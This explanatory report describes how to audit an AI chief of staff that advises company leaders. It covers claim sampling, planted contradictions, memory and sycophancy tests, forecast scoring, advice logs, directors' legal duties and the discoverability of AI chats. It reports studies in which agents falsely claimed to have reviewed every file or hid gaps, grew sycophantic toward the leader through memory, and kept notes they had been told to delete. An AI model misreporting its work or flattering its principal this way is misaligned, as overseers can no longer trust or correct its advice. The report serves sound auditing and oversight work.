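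The agent can also displace human dissent. Colleagues who expect it to raise awkward points may stop preparing their own. If they know that it reads their messages, they may stop writing down their doubts, which would make the record less useful to the agent too. In the Korean experiment, juniors sent about as many messages when the agent raised its own objections as they did without it. That is mildly reassuring, but a 20-minute chat can't reveal habits that take months to form. A sensible precaution is to collect people's objections before showing them the agent's. If someone needs the agent to pass on a concern, they should be able to approve the wording and choose when it appears, as Lee and colleagues propose. These controls are also untested, and relaying worked so badly that it shouldn't be the normal route for bad news.

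Finally, a challenge from an AI can make people feel better about a decision without altering it, so a leader may wrongly cite "the AI challenged us" as proof that the decision was rigorous. Juniors in the Korean experiment were more satisfied with the result when the agent objected, although the decisions hardly changed. In Frontier Autolab, the company that never built anything scored highest for its decisions. It is better to judge objections by what they changed, such as a figure that someone corrected, a condition added to a contract or an option dropped. The organisation should also record which objections later proved wrong, so that an agent that objects to everything gets no credit for occasionally being right. Ghosh plans to measure the accuracy of all recorded dissent in a future version of the simulation but has no results yet.

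## How can its advice be tested?

An organisation can test an AI chief of staff by checking samples of its work, planting known errors and repeating these checks when something changes. Each of these six tests misses some problems, so the results are most useful together. None of the trials in the last column involved an AI chief of staff advising a real leader.

| Test | What to measure | Closest published trials |
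|---|---|---|
| Check a random sample of claims | Share of claims with a source that supports them and was in force | Commercial research products and coding agents |
| Plant contradictions and superseded decisions | Share the agent reports, and its false alarms | Commercial models reading altered documents |
| Change the memory, the name or the order of options | Proposals on which the recommendation changes | Models with invented memories |
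| Score forecasts | Brier score and calibration | Models answering public forecasting questions |
| Review memory entries | Share that are stale, unsupported or flattering | A vendor's demonstration with invented data |
| Repeat the tests after a change | Results that got better or worse | Comparisons between models |

### Check a random sample of claims

An auditor draws perhaps 100 factual claims at random from recent briefings, and a person traces each one to its source. A leader who checks only the claims that surprise her will miss errors that sound plausible.

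The checker notes whether the cited document exists and whether the cited passage supports the claim. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work with medical records, scores the two separately, because a real passage on the right subject may not support the claim.

The checker also needs to establish whether a cited decision was in force. A company could copy the procedure in *NitiBench+* (2026), a set of questions on Thai law. The procedure compares the version of a law in force on the date of a court's decision with the current version and labels the citation unchanged, amended or repealed. An answer that relies on several citations gets the worst of their labels. For a briefing, the checker would compare the version of the decision in force on the date the question was about with the version the agent used.

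An auditor who doesn't know a briefing's date would count many correct answers as mistakes. *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026) reports that 36% of 78,361 published answers to legal questions cite at least one law no longer in force. Most of these were right when written, but 8,116 cite a law that had already expired or been repealed by then.

Tests need to check the agent's answer as well as whether it opened the right file. In an example from *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a DeepSeek model had to name the main legal basis for customs rules as of May 2024. It named an Act of 1969 instead of the Act of 2023 that had replaced it, even though the relevant document was in its context window.

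Checkers need written rules, or two of them may report different error rates for the same briefing. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) instructs checkers to search the source for paraphrases as well as exact words, and to look for a citation in the surrounding text if a sentence has none.

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) similarly checked commercial products that search the web, including Perplexity, Copilot and ChatGPT. They split each answer into statements and compared every statement with the sources. Among the products that write long research reports, 40% to 80% of citations were accurate. A language model made the roughly 80,000 comparisons, and its judgments correlated only moderately (0.62) with people's on a sample of 100. A company checking 100 claims can have people do it. If they find 10 errors, the true error rate is probably between about 5% and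 17%, which is precise enough to show that a system is unreliable but not to rank two similar ones.

Some of the claims in the sample should be about the agent's own work, such as "I reviewed all the board papers." The auditor can check these against the log of files the agent opened. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of check on 12 models in commercial coding tools. The five tasks used invented files, and one was to turn a software team's backlog into a planning brief. All the files would have fitted in the models' context windows, and a file counted as opened if the agent read one distinctive line in it. Agents still left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either falsely claimed a full review or didn't disclose the gap.

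False claims of a full review are a problem for the quality of the advice as well as its honesty. Agents that made such claims missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

Checking a sample of claims can't reveal what a briefing left out. *CliniCARE-Bench* partly addresses this by listing the documents that govern each case and counting how many the report cites. A company would need someone who knows the subject to write that list. Checking claims against their sources also won't catch errors in the sources themselves.

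### Plant contradictions and superseded decisions

To measure what the agent overlooks, the auditor needs files whose problems are known. The auditor copies part of the company's files, changes some of them and connects the copy to a separate installation of the agent. The separation is important because the agent might otherwise save a planted memo in its working memory and cite it in a real briefing.

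In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) show how to plant a contradiction. They took the files for 11 legal due-diligence tasks, in which an agent looks for problems in a company's documents, and created 73 conflicts by changing a figure in some places but not others. The agents then received the ordinary instructions, with no hint that anything was wrong.

The auditor plants a superseded decision by adding a dated memo that reverses an existing policy, then asks the AI which policy applies now and which applied before. The company test used by Yehia and colleagues is a useful model for scoring because it gives partial credit, so an agent can earn marks for its decision even if it loses some for the reason it gives.

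An auditor needs to check every planted problem before the test, because otherwise a missed problem might be the auditor's mistake. Smyth and colleagues confirmed that a model could find each defect when given only the relevant files, that it stopped reporting the defect once they removed it, and that it needed all the files they had listed to find it.

Two numbers then summarise the result. Recall is the share of planted problems that the agent reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are genuine. Suppose the auditor plants 20 contradictions and the agent reports 30, of which 15 are planted. Of the other 15, five turn out to be real contradictions that were already in the company's files, and ten are false alarms.

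recall = 15/20 = 75%

precision = (15 + 5)/30 = 67%

An auditor who treated every unplanted report as false would put precision at 50% and overlook five real problems.

Precision, the share of a tool's reports that are right, is often lower than the share of real contradictions it finds. *LegalWiz* (2025) tested one detector that found 81.6% of the contradictions within legal documents, but only 37.3% of its reports were right. A language model found slightly fewer, 76.3%, with a precision of 74.4%. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026), the best setup reached a precision of only 26.3% on real privacy policies, so a leader would have to investigate about three false reports out of every four. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) measures false alarms directly by pairing each document that contains planted contradictions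 with a copy that has none, and a company can do the same.

The agents in the due-diligence test missed most of the conflicts. An agent working alone flagged 16.2% of them. The rate rose to 24.2% when a lead agent could choose to use helper agents, but fell to 13.2% when it had to leave all the reading to them. In that last setup, the helpers together read both conflicting figures in 68.7% of cases, compared with 50.2% for an agent working alone, but their summaries for the lead agent usually left out one or both figures.

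The activity logs showed this, and they are as useful to a company as the score. If the agent never opened one of the documents, better search might help. If helpers opened both but the lead agent received only one figure, the company should change how the helpers report. It could also give documents that are likely to conflict to the same helper. The system flagged 34.2% of the conflicts when one helper had read both figures, compared with 10.0% when different helpers had each read one.

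Planted errors should resemble real ones, because an auditor who plants crude errors will probably overestimate how many real ones the agent finds. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) put three kinds of error into academic papers and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. On small sets of papers, it found 9 of 12 absurd phrases, such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain", but only 6 of 12 reversed claims, such as "deteriorations" in place of "improvements".

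In the last part of that study, the model found 4 of 144 errors and invented others, including a "telepathic squirrel". Parekh and colleagues attribute this mainly to the larger workload. But the papers came in batches of eight, and the model had found 15 of 21 errors in a batch of seven. It had to fetch the papers from web links and may have failed to open them, as the researchers acknowledge. An auditor should confirm that the agent can open the test files before drawing conclusions about its judgement.

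The answer key can also be wrong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) argues that a single correct answer is justified only when the policy and the facts of the case determine it. If a travel policy doesn't cover trips that a customer pays for, an agent that asks for clarification should get full marks.

### Change the memory, the name or the order of options

Memory can make an AI adviser more agreeable. An auditor can check whether this is happening in a particular company by collecting proposals the leader has views on, submitting each one twice, once with the adviser's memory on and once with it off, and comparing the answers. Everything else stays the same, including the documents supplied.

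Suppose the agent endorses 41 of 50 proposals with memory and 32 without.

| | Endorsed without memory | Not endorsed without memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed with memory | 29 | 12 | 41 |
| Not endorsed with memory | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Total | 32 | 18 | 50 |

Memory changed the answer from rejection to endorsement on 12 of the 50 proposals and from endorsement to rejection on 3, a net gain of 9 endorsements, or 18 percentage points. The other 35 proposals got the same answer both times, so they don't show the direction of the effect.

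If memory had no systematic effect, each of the 15 changes would be as likely to go one way as the other, like 15 tosses of a fair coin. An exact sign test calculates how often coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3, in either direction:

p = 2 × (455 + 105 + 15 + 1)/2¹⁵ = 1,152/32,768 ≈ 0.035

The numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways to get 12, 13, 14 and 15 heads. A split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 28 tests, which is reasonable evidence that memory makes this agent endorse more proposals. The test assumes that the proposals are separate, so ten versions of the same merger plan shouldn't count as ten proposals.

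Next, the auditor removes the leader's name and anything else that identifies the proposal as hers, including phrases she is known for. If endorsements fall when the proposal seems to come from a junior manager, the agent is responding to rank. Finally, the auditor reverses the options, so that "buy or lease" becomes "lease or buy". The order of options affected ChatGPT's strategic advice and may affect this agent's too.

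Running three comparisons makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance. If none of the changes had any effect and the tests were independent, at least one p-value would still fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 about 14% of the time. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.017 here. The memory comparison's p-value of 0.035 is above that, so the auditor should repeat the comparison with new proposals before reporting a fault.

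Pulipaka and colleagues ran two versions of the memory comparison on models with invented memories. In the first, they turned memory off, and the average sycophancy rate across five models was still about 30%, so the auditor should not attribute all the agreement to memory. In the second, they gave the model another user's memories, and between 6% and 42% of cases failed, depending on the model. This swap helps separate the effect of a memory's contents from the effect of having any memory. A company could give the agent the memory of an invented leader with the opposite opinions and see whether its recommendations change to match.

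Their method also had a weakness that a company can avoid. The language model that marked the answers could see the user's memories even when the model under test couldn't, so it may have mistaken coincidental agreement for deference. Whoever decides whether an answer counts as an endorsement shouldn't know which condition it came from.

The number of attempts has to be equal too, because answers vary from one run to the next. GPT-5.2's sycophancy rate was 36% on a single attempt, but 59% when a failure in any of three attempts counted. Running the 50 proposals twice with memory on would show how many answers change even when the setup stays the same.

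The comparison shows that memory affects the advice, but not that the effect is bad. Memory may have improved the answers by supplying a relevant fact, such as a regulator's approval of one of the projects. Somebody who knows the business has to read the 15 answers that changed and decide which version of each was better. If the software allows it, removing only the leader's opinions from memory and keeping the company's facts would better isolate the effect of those opinions.

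### Score forecasts

Some advice contains a prediction that the leader can later check, such as "There is an 80% chance that the supplier will deliver by June." The Brier score measures how far a set of such forecasts was from what happened:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

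Suppose the agent makes ten forecasts at 80% and six of the events happen. Each of those six adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and each of the other four adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64:

(6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64)/10 = 0.28

The agent did worse than someone who answered 50% every time. It was also poorly calibrated on these ten forecasts, meaning that its stated probabilities didn't match how often the events happened. It said 80% each time, but only 60% of the events happened. If it had said 60% each time, it would have scored 0.24.

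Ten forecasts are too few for a firm verdict. Even if every event really had an 80% chance, six or fewer would happen about 12% of the time. The forecasts also need to be reasonably independent. If all ten depend on whether there is a recession, they are closer to a single forecast. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that a forecaster can top a ranking by guessing the outcome of one major event, such as an election, and basing every other answer on that guess.

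A well-calibrated agent can also be useless. If 60% of a company's projects finish late, an agent that gives every project a 60% chance of finishing late is well calibrated, but it doesn't help anyone decide which projects to rescue. A better test is to compare the agent's forecasts with another forecaster's on the same questions. Researchers often use the average forecast of a crowd, and a leader can use her own if she writes it down before she sees the agent's.

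Few strategic decisions can be scored this way. "The acquisition will strengthen our position" has no date or agreed test. "At least 90% of the acquired company's customers will still be with us in December 2027" can be scored, but it covers only part of the decision and takes more than a year to check. A company makes few decisions of this size, and it sees only the results of the option it chose. If it follows advice not to buy a competitor, it will never find out how the purchase would have gone. A forecast can also change the outcome, as when a warning that a supplier will be late prompts someone to call the supplier.

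A good outcome does not prove that the advice was good. Suppose a product launch has a 30% chance of earning €20 million and a 70% chance of losing €10 million. On average it loses €1 million:

0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10 = −1

Suppose a company is considering a project that would lose money on average but has a 30% chance of making a profit. An adviser who recommends it on financial grounds is wrong, but will look right if the project makes a profit. A reviewer should therefore also judge the advice on what the company could have known at the time, preferably before learning the outcome.

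### Why tests on past decisions can fail

Waiting for forecasts to resolve is slow. A faster test, which researchers call backtesting, is to give the agent an old decision and see whether it recommends what turned out best. The test fails if the model already has information about what happened. For example, if a model is asked to advise, as of January 2020, on a ten-year lease for a large office, its training data will include the pandemic that followed. Any caution about the lease may therefore come from hindsight, even if the data includes nothing about the company.

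Telling the model to ignore later events doesn't solve this. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that models can't reliably identify which parts of their knowledge date from after a given day. It proposes splitting the reasons for a forecast into claims, dating each one and keeping only those that pass the date check.

Even partial knowledge of the outcome can greatly reduce a model's measured forecasting error. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model leakage as a pull from an honest forecast towards the true outcome. Suppose a model would honestly have given an event a 40% chance, and the event happened. Its squared error would have been 0.36. If a vague memory of the news pulls the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.09.

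The usual way to detect leakage, where a model has already seen the answers in training, is to compare its scores on events from before and after its training ended. Zhang and Stadie show that this comparison is misleading. They gave five leading models questions that resolved only after the models' training ended, so none could have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions, which auditors would take as a sign of leakage. This happens because a model knows more about the world just before its training ended than about the world a year later.

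A better comparison uses a second model whose training ended before any of the events. Suppose the adviser's average error is 0.06 higher for events after its training than for events before it, and the second model's error rises by 0.02 between the same periods. The second model can't have memorised any of the answers, so its 0.02 rise reflects ordinary loss of knowledge, and leakage accounts for the adviser's remaining 0.04. This holds only if both models' knowledge would otherwise have become outdated in the same way, and using a much weaker second model would exaggerate the leakage.

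The documents can leak the answer too. Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "wuhan", restricted to pages from before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology. Later events had probably influenced how the search engine ranked those pages. In a company, someone may have updated a 2022 project file in 2024 without changing its date. A backup made at the time is safer than today's files with a date filter.

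The choice of files can also reveal the answer. In Ghosh's simulation, the company's briefing for 1990 highlighted a recent proposal at the physics laboratory CERN for a system of linked documents, which became the World Wide Web. The proposal existed in 1990, but few briefings written then would have singled it out. Ghosh found that the simulated company's scores rose from period to period while the judge's marks for avoiding hindsight fell, so the apparent learning could have been recall of what actually happened. An auditor who knows that a supplier went bankrupt may likewise pick out the one email warning of it, so the agent should search the whole backup itself.

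Invented histories avoid the problem, since no model has read about them, but they may not resemble the company's own decisions. Paleka and colleagues think the best test is forecasts of events that haven't happened yet, each scored once its outcome is known. Past decisions are still useful for the narrower test of whether the agent finds the documents that mattered.

### Review what it has stored

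The auditor should read a random sample of the agent's memory entries and every entry about the leader or a decision still under discussion. The auditor gives each entry up to three labels.

| Label | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Stale | Trips over €1,000 need approval | Look for a later decision |
| Unsupported | The company left the supplier because of late deliveries | Find a source that an agent didn't write |
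| Flattering | The chief executive has excellent instincts about acquisitions | Ask what evidence would show this, and whether the entry is needed |

The leader shouldn't be the only person reviewing the agent's notes, since she may not object to the flattering ones. After someone corrects or deletes a note, the auditor should ask the agent a question that depends on it, because agents sometimes keep notes they were told to remove.

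Entries that were correct when the agent saved them will go out of date. Among the Vietnamese legal answers, 16% of those published in 2026 and 57% of those from 2023 cited a law no longer in force. Company policies may change faster or slower than Vietnamese law, but a review date on each entry would be a sensible precaution.

This test is practical only if people can read the memory. The chip maker NVIDIA has published a design for an AI chief of staff that stores what it knows about people, projects and priorities in ordinary text pages, separate from the source documents. When an answer is wrong, a developer can trace the fault to the source, the stored page, the search or the model's final decision. Users can also overrule the agent's ranking of tasks. The system adds each correction to a log without erasing earlier ones, and it can turn repeated corrections into a short statement of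 preferences that the user can edit or delete.

NVIDIA's results are less informative than they look. With this memory, accuracy on 186 questions rose from 82.8% to 90.9%. Accuracy on facts that had changed rose from 60% to 100%, but only five questions covered such facts, so the increase was from three correct answers to five. A measure of faithfulness to the documents fell from 100% to 92.3%, a drop of one answer in 13. The people and messages in the published example are invented, and NVIDIA doesn't report an audit of the stored pages.

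A true and well-supported memory entry can still do harm if the agent applies it to an unrelated matter. Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether memories from one part of a user's life, such as schooling, inappropriately influenced answers about another, such as health. They had looked for difficult cases, and in 53% of them the median model made this error in at least one of three attempts. An auditor can't find this kind of fault by reading the entries one at a time, and has to compare the agent's answers with and without the entry.

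### Repeat the tests when the system changes

A new model can be better at one duty and worse at another. In the due-diligence test, GPT-6 Luna flagged slightly more conflicts than the older GPT-5.6 Luna when working alone, 17.1% against 15.8%. When both could choose whether to use helpers, the older model flagged more, 23.3% against 19.2%. These gaps are small enough to be chance, but they give no reason to assume that an upgrade will improve the advice. Pulipaka and colleagues found a clearer trade-off between models from different suppliers. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to use helpful memories in 2% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 23%, but Claude was sycophantic more often. A company that repeated only the memory recall questions would choose Claude and miss its greater sycophancy.

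Other changes can matter as much as a new model. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 15.8% of the conflicts on its own and 30.1% when it could use helpers. So a company should also repeat the tests when the vendor changes the agent's instructions, search software or memory. Paleka and colleagues note that most developers don't alter a model after releasing it under a version name, but the standing instructions around it can change without a new version. Asking the agent the same few questions every week would help catch unannounced changes.

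The old and new systems should answer the same questions before the company switches, so that the auditor can compare them case by case. Suppose the old system finds 14 of 20 planted contradictions and the new one finds 12, missing five that the old one found but finding three that the old one missed. The sign test gives a p-value of about 0.73, so this is no evidence that the new system is worse overall. The auditor should still examine the five missed cases, because they may have something in common, such as all involving scanned contracts.

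Part of the test should be new each time, because developers can tune a system to questions they have seen, and an agent with lasting memory may have stored the answers from the last audit.

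## What records should be kept, and who answers for the decision?

An auditor can measure how often an AI chief of staff is wrong, but a shareholder, judge or successor who questions a particular decision needs a record of what the agent told the leader and what she did about it. The leader is responsible for the decision because company law in several countries expects directors to use their own judgement, whoever or whatever advised them, and a good record lets her show that she did.

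### The advice log

An advice log has one entry for each piece of advice. This example uses the same invented software company as before, which closed its Berlin office in 2024.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question as asked | 6 October 2026: "Should we reopen the Berlin office?" |
| Leader's view beforehand | In favour |
| Documents the model received | Board paper and minutes, March 2024; email from the head of engineering, April 2026; German sales report, September 2026 |
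| Memory entries it received | "The chief executive regrets closing Berlin", saved June 2026 |
| Model and instructions | Version 5.5; standing instructions of 1 September 2026 |
| Answer | Take reopening to the board, because German sales of €5.4 million have passed its €5 million condition |
| Stated confidence | 70% that sales will stay above €5 million in 2027 |
| Objections | The head of engineering expects resignations; the finance chief says the rent figure is two years old |
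| What the leader did, and why | Waited until November for a new rent quote and a survey of the Berlin staff, since either could reverse the case |

The leader enters her own view before she sees the answer, and people fill in the last two rows. The software should record the rest as it answers, because nobody could reliably reconstruct it later. The list of documents has to include files the answer doesn't cite, because they may still have affected it and because a file missing from the list points to a fault in the search.

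An auditor would probably first notice the memory entry about the chief executive's regret. The answer never mentions that regret, but the auditor can rerun the question without the entry and see whether the recommendation changes.

The log needs either a copy of each file or its fingerprint, because a title and date don't identify which version of an edited document was used. A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters them. It shows that a file has changed but can't restore the old text, so the company must also keep the old version. Nobody, including the leader, should be able to rewrite a log entry, and corrections should be added as new, dated entries.

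A leader can't write careful reasons for thirty answers a day. The software can log everything, but she only needs to explain decisions above some threshold, such as those that go to the board or could lead to someone losing their job.

### Why the agent's own explanation is not enough

If someone asks the agent later why it gave the advice, which is easier than keeping a record, the reply will be new text. In a later session, the model has no trace of the earlier computation beyond what the system saved. It can produce a plausible reason whether or not that reason affected the advice.

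A reason given with the original answer can be misleading too. Reversing the order of two options changed ChatGPT's strategic advice, but a model that recommends leasing a building will probably cite cash flow, not the fact that "lease" was listed first. Smyth and colleagues found that agents also misreport plain facts about their own work, such as which files they have read.

The log should still include the agent's stated reasons as part of its answer, because an auditor can check them against the documents. The log records what the model received but not which item changed its answer. Rerunning the question with one item removed is the closest an auditor can get to finding out.

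### Who should audit it

The leader who receives the advice should not control the auditor's pay or job. This recommendation is based on ordinary audit practice and on cases like Krafton, where the executive who warned the chief executive worked for him. It is not based on any trial of AI advisers.

In a large company, the natural choice to check the agent is the head of internal audit, if that person reports to a committee of independent directors, or an outside firm hired by that committee. For a minister or agency head, it might be a national audit office, an inspector general or a committee of the legislature. The vendor would be less independent because it has an interest in a good result. So would an employee who maintains the agent, like the digital gardener at Weber Shandwick, because she would be checking her own choices about what it remembers.

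The auditor needs to be able to read the log without going through the agent, choose which entries to examine, and take a finding to the board without the leader's permission. This arrangement is weaker in a company whose founder controls most of the votes, because the founder can replace the board. An outside auditor with a fixed term would help a little there.

### AlgorithmWatch's principles

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that studies automated decision-making, published guidelines in 2026 for politicians, advisers and officials who consult chatbots. Helming and Marsh, in *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, base them on three principles:

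1. Users should treat every output as a first draft containing choices they didn't make.
2. Users must show how they challenged or accepted those choices.
3. The organisation should treat learning to use AI as joint work, in which people record and discuss their experiences.

In practice, one named person is responsible for each use of a chatbot, and another checks it. The responsible person must record what the chatbot contributed, what they accepted or doubted, and whether they considered other ways of framing the issue. In a worked example, an official in a fictional transport department lists the interests at stake before opening the chatbot, so that a manager can later see what changed. The log above includes a row for the leader's prior view for the same reason.

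The first principle suits companies well, although some of the choices in an AI chief of staff's draft may be ones the leader made earlier and the AI saved in its memory.

The second principle needs adapting. Under the guidelines, a specialist or a more senior colleague does the checking, but a chief executive has no senior colleague, so the independent auditor has to do it. The guidelines also apply whenever a chatbot's selection or framing might influence a decision. That covers nearly every briefing an AI chief of staff writes, which is another reason for a threshold.

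The third is the hardest to transfer. Officials can usually discuss how they prepared a brief on traffic, but a chief executive can't circulate the log of a secret takeover bid. The company could instead share the auditor's general findings, for example that the agent keeps presenting job cuts only as savings.

Helming and Marsh wrote mainly about people typing questions into a chatbot, and warn that their examples may not fit agents. One of their main checks is to vary the prompt. An agent that raises a matter on its own initiative has no prompt to vary, so its log should record what triggered it, such as a missed deadline or sales passing €5 million.

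### How far directors may rely on it

Section 173 of the United Kingdom's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgment. India's Companies Act has a similar rule, while Singapore's requires reasonable diligence, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). Directors can still take advice under these laws, but the law protects their reliance on only some advisers.

The most detailed discussion of where AI fits in the law comes from Australia. In *Corporate responsibility and directors’ duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence*, Bell (2026), the Chief Justice of New South Wales, went through three protections in the Corporations Act. This was a lecture rather than a ruling, and he left many questions open because they may come before him in court.

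| Provision | Whom it protects | Difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Section 190 | A director who delegated a power to someone she reasonably believed reliable and competent | The Act allows delegation only to a person, and an AI isn't one |
| Section 189 | A director who relied in good faith on information from staff, experts or other directors, after assessing it independently | A person has to give or prepare the information, and the director may have no way to assess how a model reached its answer |
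| Section 180(2) | A director who made an informed business judgment in good faith and rationally believed it was best for the company | A director who simply adopts an AI's recommendation may have made no judgment of her own |

On the last of these, Bell thought it "extremely doubtful" that such a director could use the defence. An earlier Australian ruling helps explain why. It held that a belief is rational if arguable reasoning supports it, even if that reasoning is unconvincing, but that the reasoning must be the director's own.

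Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, protects directors who reasonably rely on officers, employees, board committees and outside experts. An article on Mondaq concludes that a board therefore has to rely on the people who use and check the AI, not on its output. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) adds that the law does not protect directors who rely blindly, even on experts. The law firm Goodwin (2026) argues that directors who use AI to inform themselves must also be reasonably informed about the AI.

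Part of the appeal of an AI chief of staff is that it answers the leader directly, without layers of staff, but those staff are the people the law lets her rely on. A company can restore some of this legal protection by having a competent employee check and sign important briefings. Bell similarly suggests that management tell the board whether it used AI to prepare board papers, how it obtained the information in them, what it verified and whether it considers the result reliable.

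Avoiding AI may also carry legal risk. Bell cites Patrick O'Malley's argument that directors have to inform themselves before deciding, and that courts may expect more of them as AI makes more information available. Bell cites no case in which a court has done so.

Few directors are likely to lose a case over AI soon. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, reported in May that no Delaware court had yet decided a claim that a board failed to oversee AI risks. *Directors Duties in the Age of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how much courts defer to directors on whether to adopt AI. A shareholder who objects will find it hard to get into court, and then to prove a breach.

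Montagnani and Passador (2026) think AI may weaken the case for that deference. Courts defer because they assume directors exercised judgement, and this is harder to assume when a decision depends on a system the directors neither understood nor questioned. A director can use the last row of the advice log to show that she had her own reasons.

### Whether a court can demand the log

The same log can count against her. *Operational AI Washing*, by the law firm Akerman, describes a board's records as both the main evidence for people suing a company and the company's main defense.

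American courts generally treat prompts, answers and chat histories much like email, according to *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026), a review by the law firm Katten. The other side in a lawsuit can demand the relevant ones, and a company must preserve them once it has reason to expect a lawsuit. Some material can stay secret. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer to get or give legal advice, and work-product protection covers material prepared for litigation.

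In February 2026, two federal courts reached different results a week apart. A magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a self-represented plaintiff hand over material about her use of ChatGPT. The judge reasoned that sharing work product with an AI didn't forfeit its protection because such programs "are tools, not persons", as quoted in Paul Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes*.

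Rakoff (2026) ruled the other way in *United States v. Heppner*, a criminal case in New York. Bradley Heppner, an executive whom prosecutors accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used the public version of Claude to work out a possible defence. About 31 documents recorded the exchanges. Rakoff held that privilege didn't apply, because Claude isn't a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to pass conversations to third parties, including government authorities. Work-product protection didn't apply either, because Heppner had acted on his own initiative. Sending the results to his lawyers afterwards didn't protect them. Rakoff left open whether he would have ruled differently if a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude.

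Later rulings have mostly favoured protection. In June, a Texas judge protected a non-lawyer's ChatGPT conversations about a lawsuit, although the plaintiff had to disclose which of the other side's documents it had shared with the chatbot (Foley, *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts*, 2026). The next day, a New York state court also protected AI work product (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT*, 2026). Trial courts made these decisions, so other courts may disagree.

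Katten expects business use by non-lawyers to get no legal protection when nobody anticipates a lawsuit, which covers most of what an AI chief of staff does. Gunderson Dettmer's *AI Tools And Confidentiality* (2026) says a secure company account helps keep a conversation confidential but does not make it privileged. The firm adds that courts have already quoted companies' AI chats as evidence of what people knew and intended.

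The most relevant ruling for AI chiefs of staff came from Connecticut in November 2026. An environmental group was suing over a fuel terminal, and its expert witness, the historian Naomi Oreskes, had used GPT-4o to filter a large set of documents. The judge held that the group had to disclose the prompts her team used to choose her documents, because they were part of the basis for her opinions. But nobody had kept a complete record of them, according to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026). The rule applies to expert witnesses, not chief executives, but an AI chief of staff also selects which documents its user sees. A company that may have to defend a decision should therefore log the agent's searches as well as its answers.

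In November 2025, Britain's Upper Tribunal said that putting a client's letters into an open tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain and gives up legal privilege, according to a passage in Charlotin's database of rulings. It thought closed tools such as Microsoft Copilot avoided this.

An agent with access to a leader's whole mailbox will also read her lawyers' advice, and may quote it in a briefing that goes to ten people. The safest course is to keep legal correspondence in a separate store, which the agent searches only when the company's lawyers have set the task.

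### When the EU AI Act treats it as high-risk

The EU AI Act classifies a system as high-risk largely according to its intended use. Annex III includes systems for recruiting people, for decisions on promotion and dismissal, for allocating tasks according to someone's behaviour or personal traits, and for monitoring and evaluating staff. An agent used to rank a company's managers before the annual pay review is probably on this list, while one that summarises the German market is not.

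Article 6 of the EU AI Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory work from its high-risk rules, but not if they profile people, which means automatically evaluating traits such as their performance or reliability. An AI chief of staff could easily end up doing this. A company might buy it for briefings, and a year later the leader might ask it which of her sales directors is struggling. If the company makes this a regular use, Article 25 may give it the duties of the system's provider, which are much heavier than a user's.

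Even an employer that only uses a high-risk system, and did not build it, must assign competent people to oversee it, keep its automatic logs for at least six months and tell affected workers about it before using it. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties for these uses to 2 December 2027. A company that starts an advice log now will already have much of the material when the duties begin.

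### Candour, confidentiality and staff privacy

A full log discourages awkward questions. A chief executive who knows that a court may read her prompts will hesitate to type "Could this product hurt someone?", even though she ought to ask it. She may instead ask it from a personal account. Better Boards' *AI in the Boardroom* (2026) reports Bell's warning that frustrated directors without an approved tool may turn to such "shadow" use. Shadow use is the worst outcome, because it leaves the company with no record of a conversation that, after *Heppner*, may also be unprotected.

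Fixed retention periods are a reasonable compromise. The company might keep full entries for major decisions for several years and delete routine ones after six months, unless the law requires longer. The software should delete entries on schedule, but stop deleting as soon as the company expects a lawsuit or investigation. Nobody should choose individual conversations to delete, as Krafton's chief executive did.

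Privacy is harder to settle, because the people whose messages fill the log never agreed to have them used as advice. Many employers can already open a work mailbox in some circumstances, but nobody has time to read 400 of them. An agent can read them all, so the company may go from rarely opening employees' mail to searching it every day for the morning briefing.

An AI chief of staff should have no access to some material, including medical records, whistleblower reports, messages to union representatives and complaints to the personnel department, most obviously those about the leader. The search software, not an instruction to the model, should block access to these files.

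Access rights also need to follow information after the agent has read it. Suppose the agent finds in a personnel file that an engineer is seriously ill, and saves the note "Don't count on her for the Berlin project." The note looks harmless because it doesn't mention her illness. But if a project manager without access to the file later asks who is available for Berlin, the agent may repeat the note. Every memory entry should carry the restrictions of the documents it came from, and the software should check that the person who will read the answer meets them. The log needs the same protection because it collects extracts from many restricted files.

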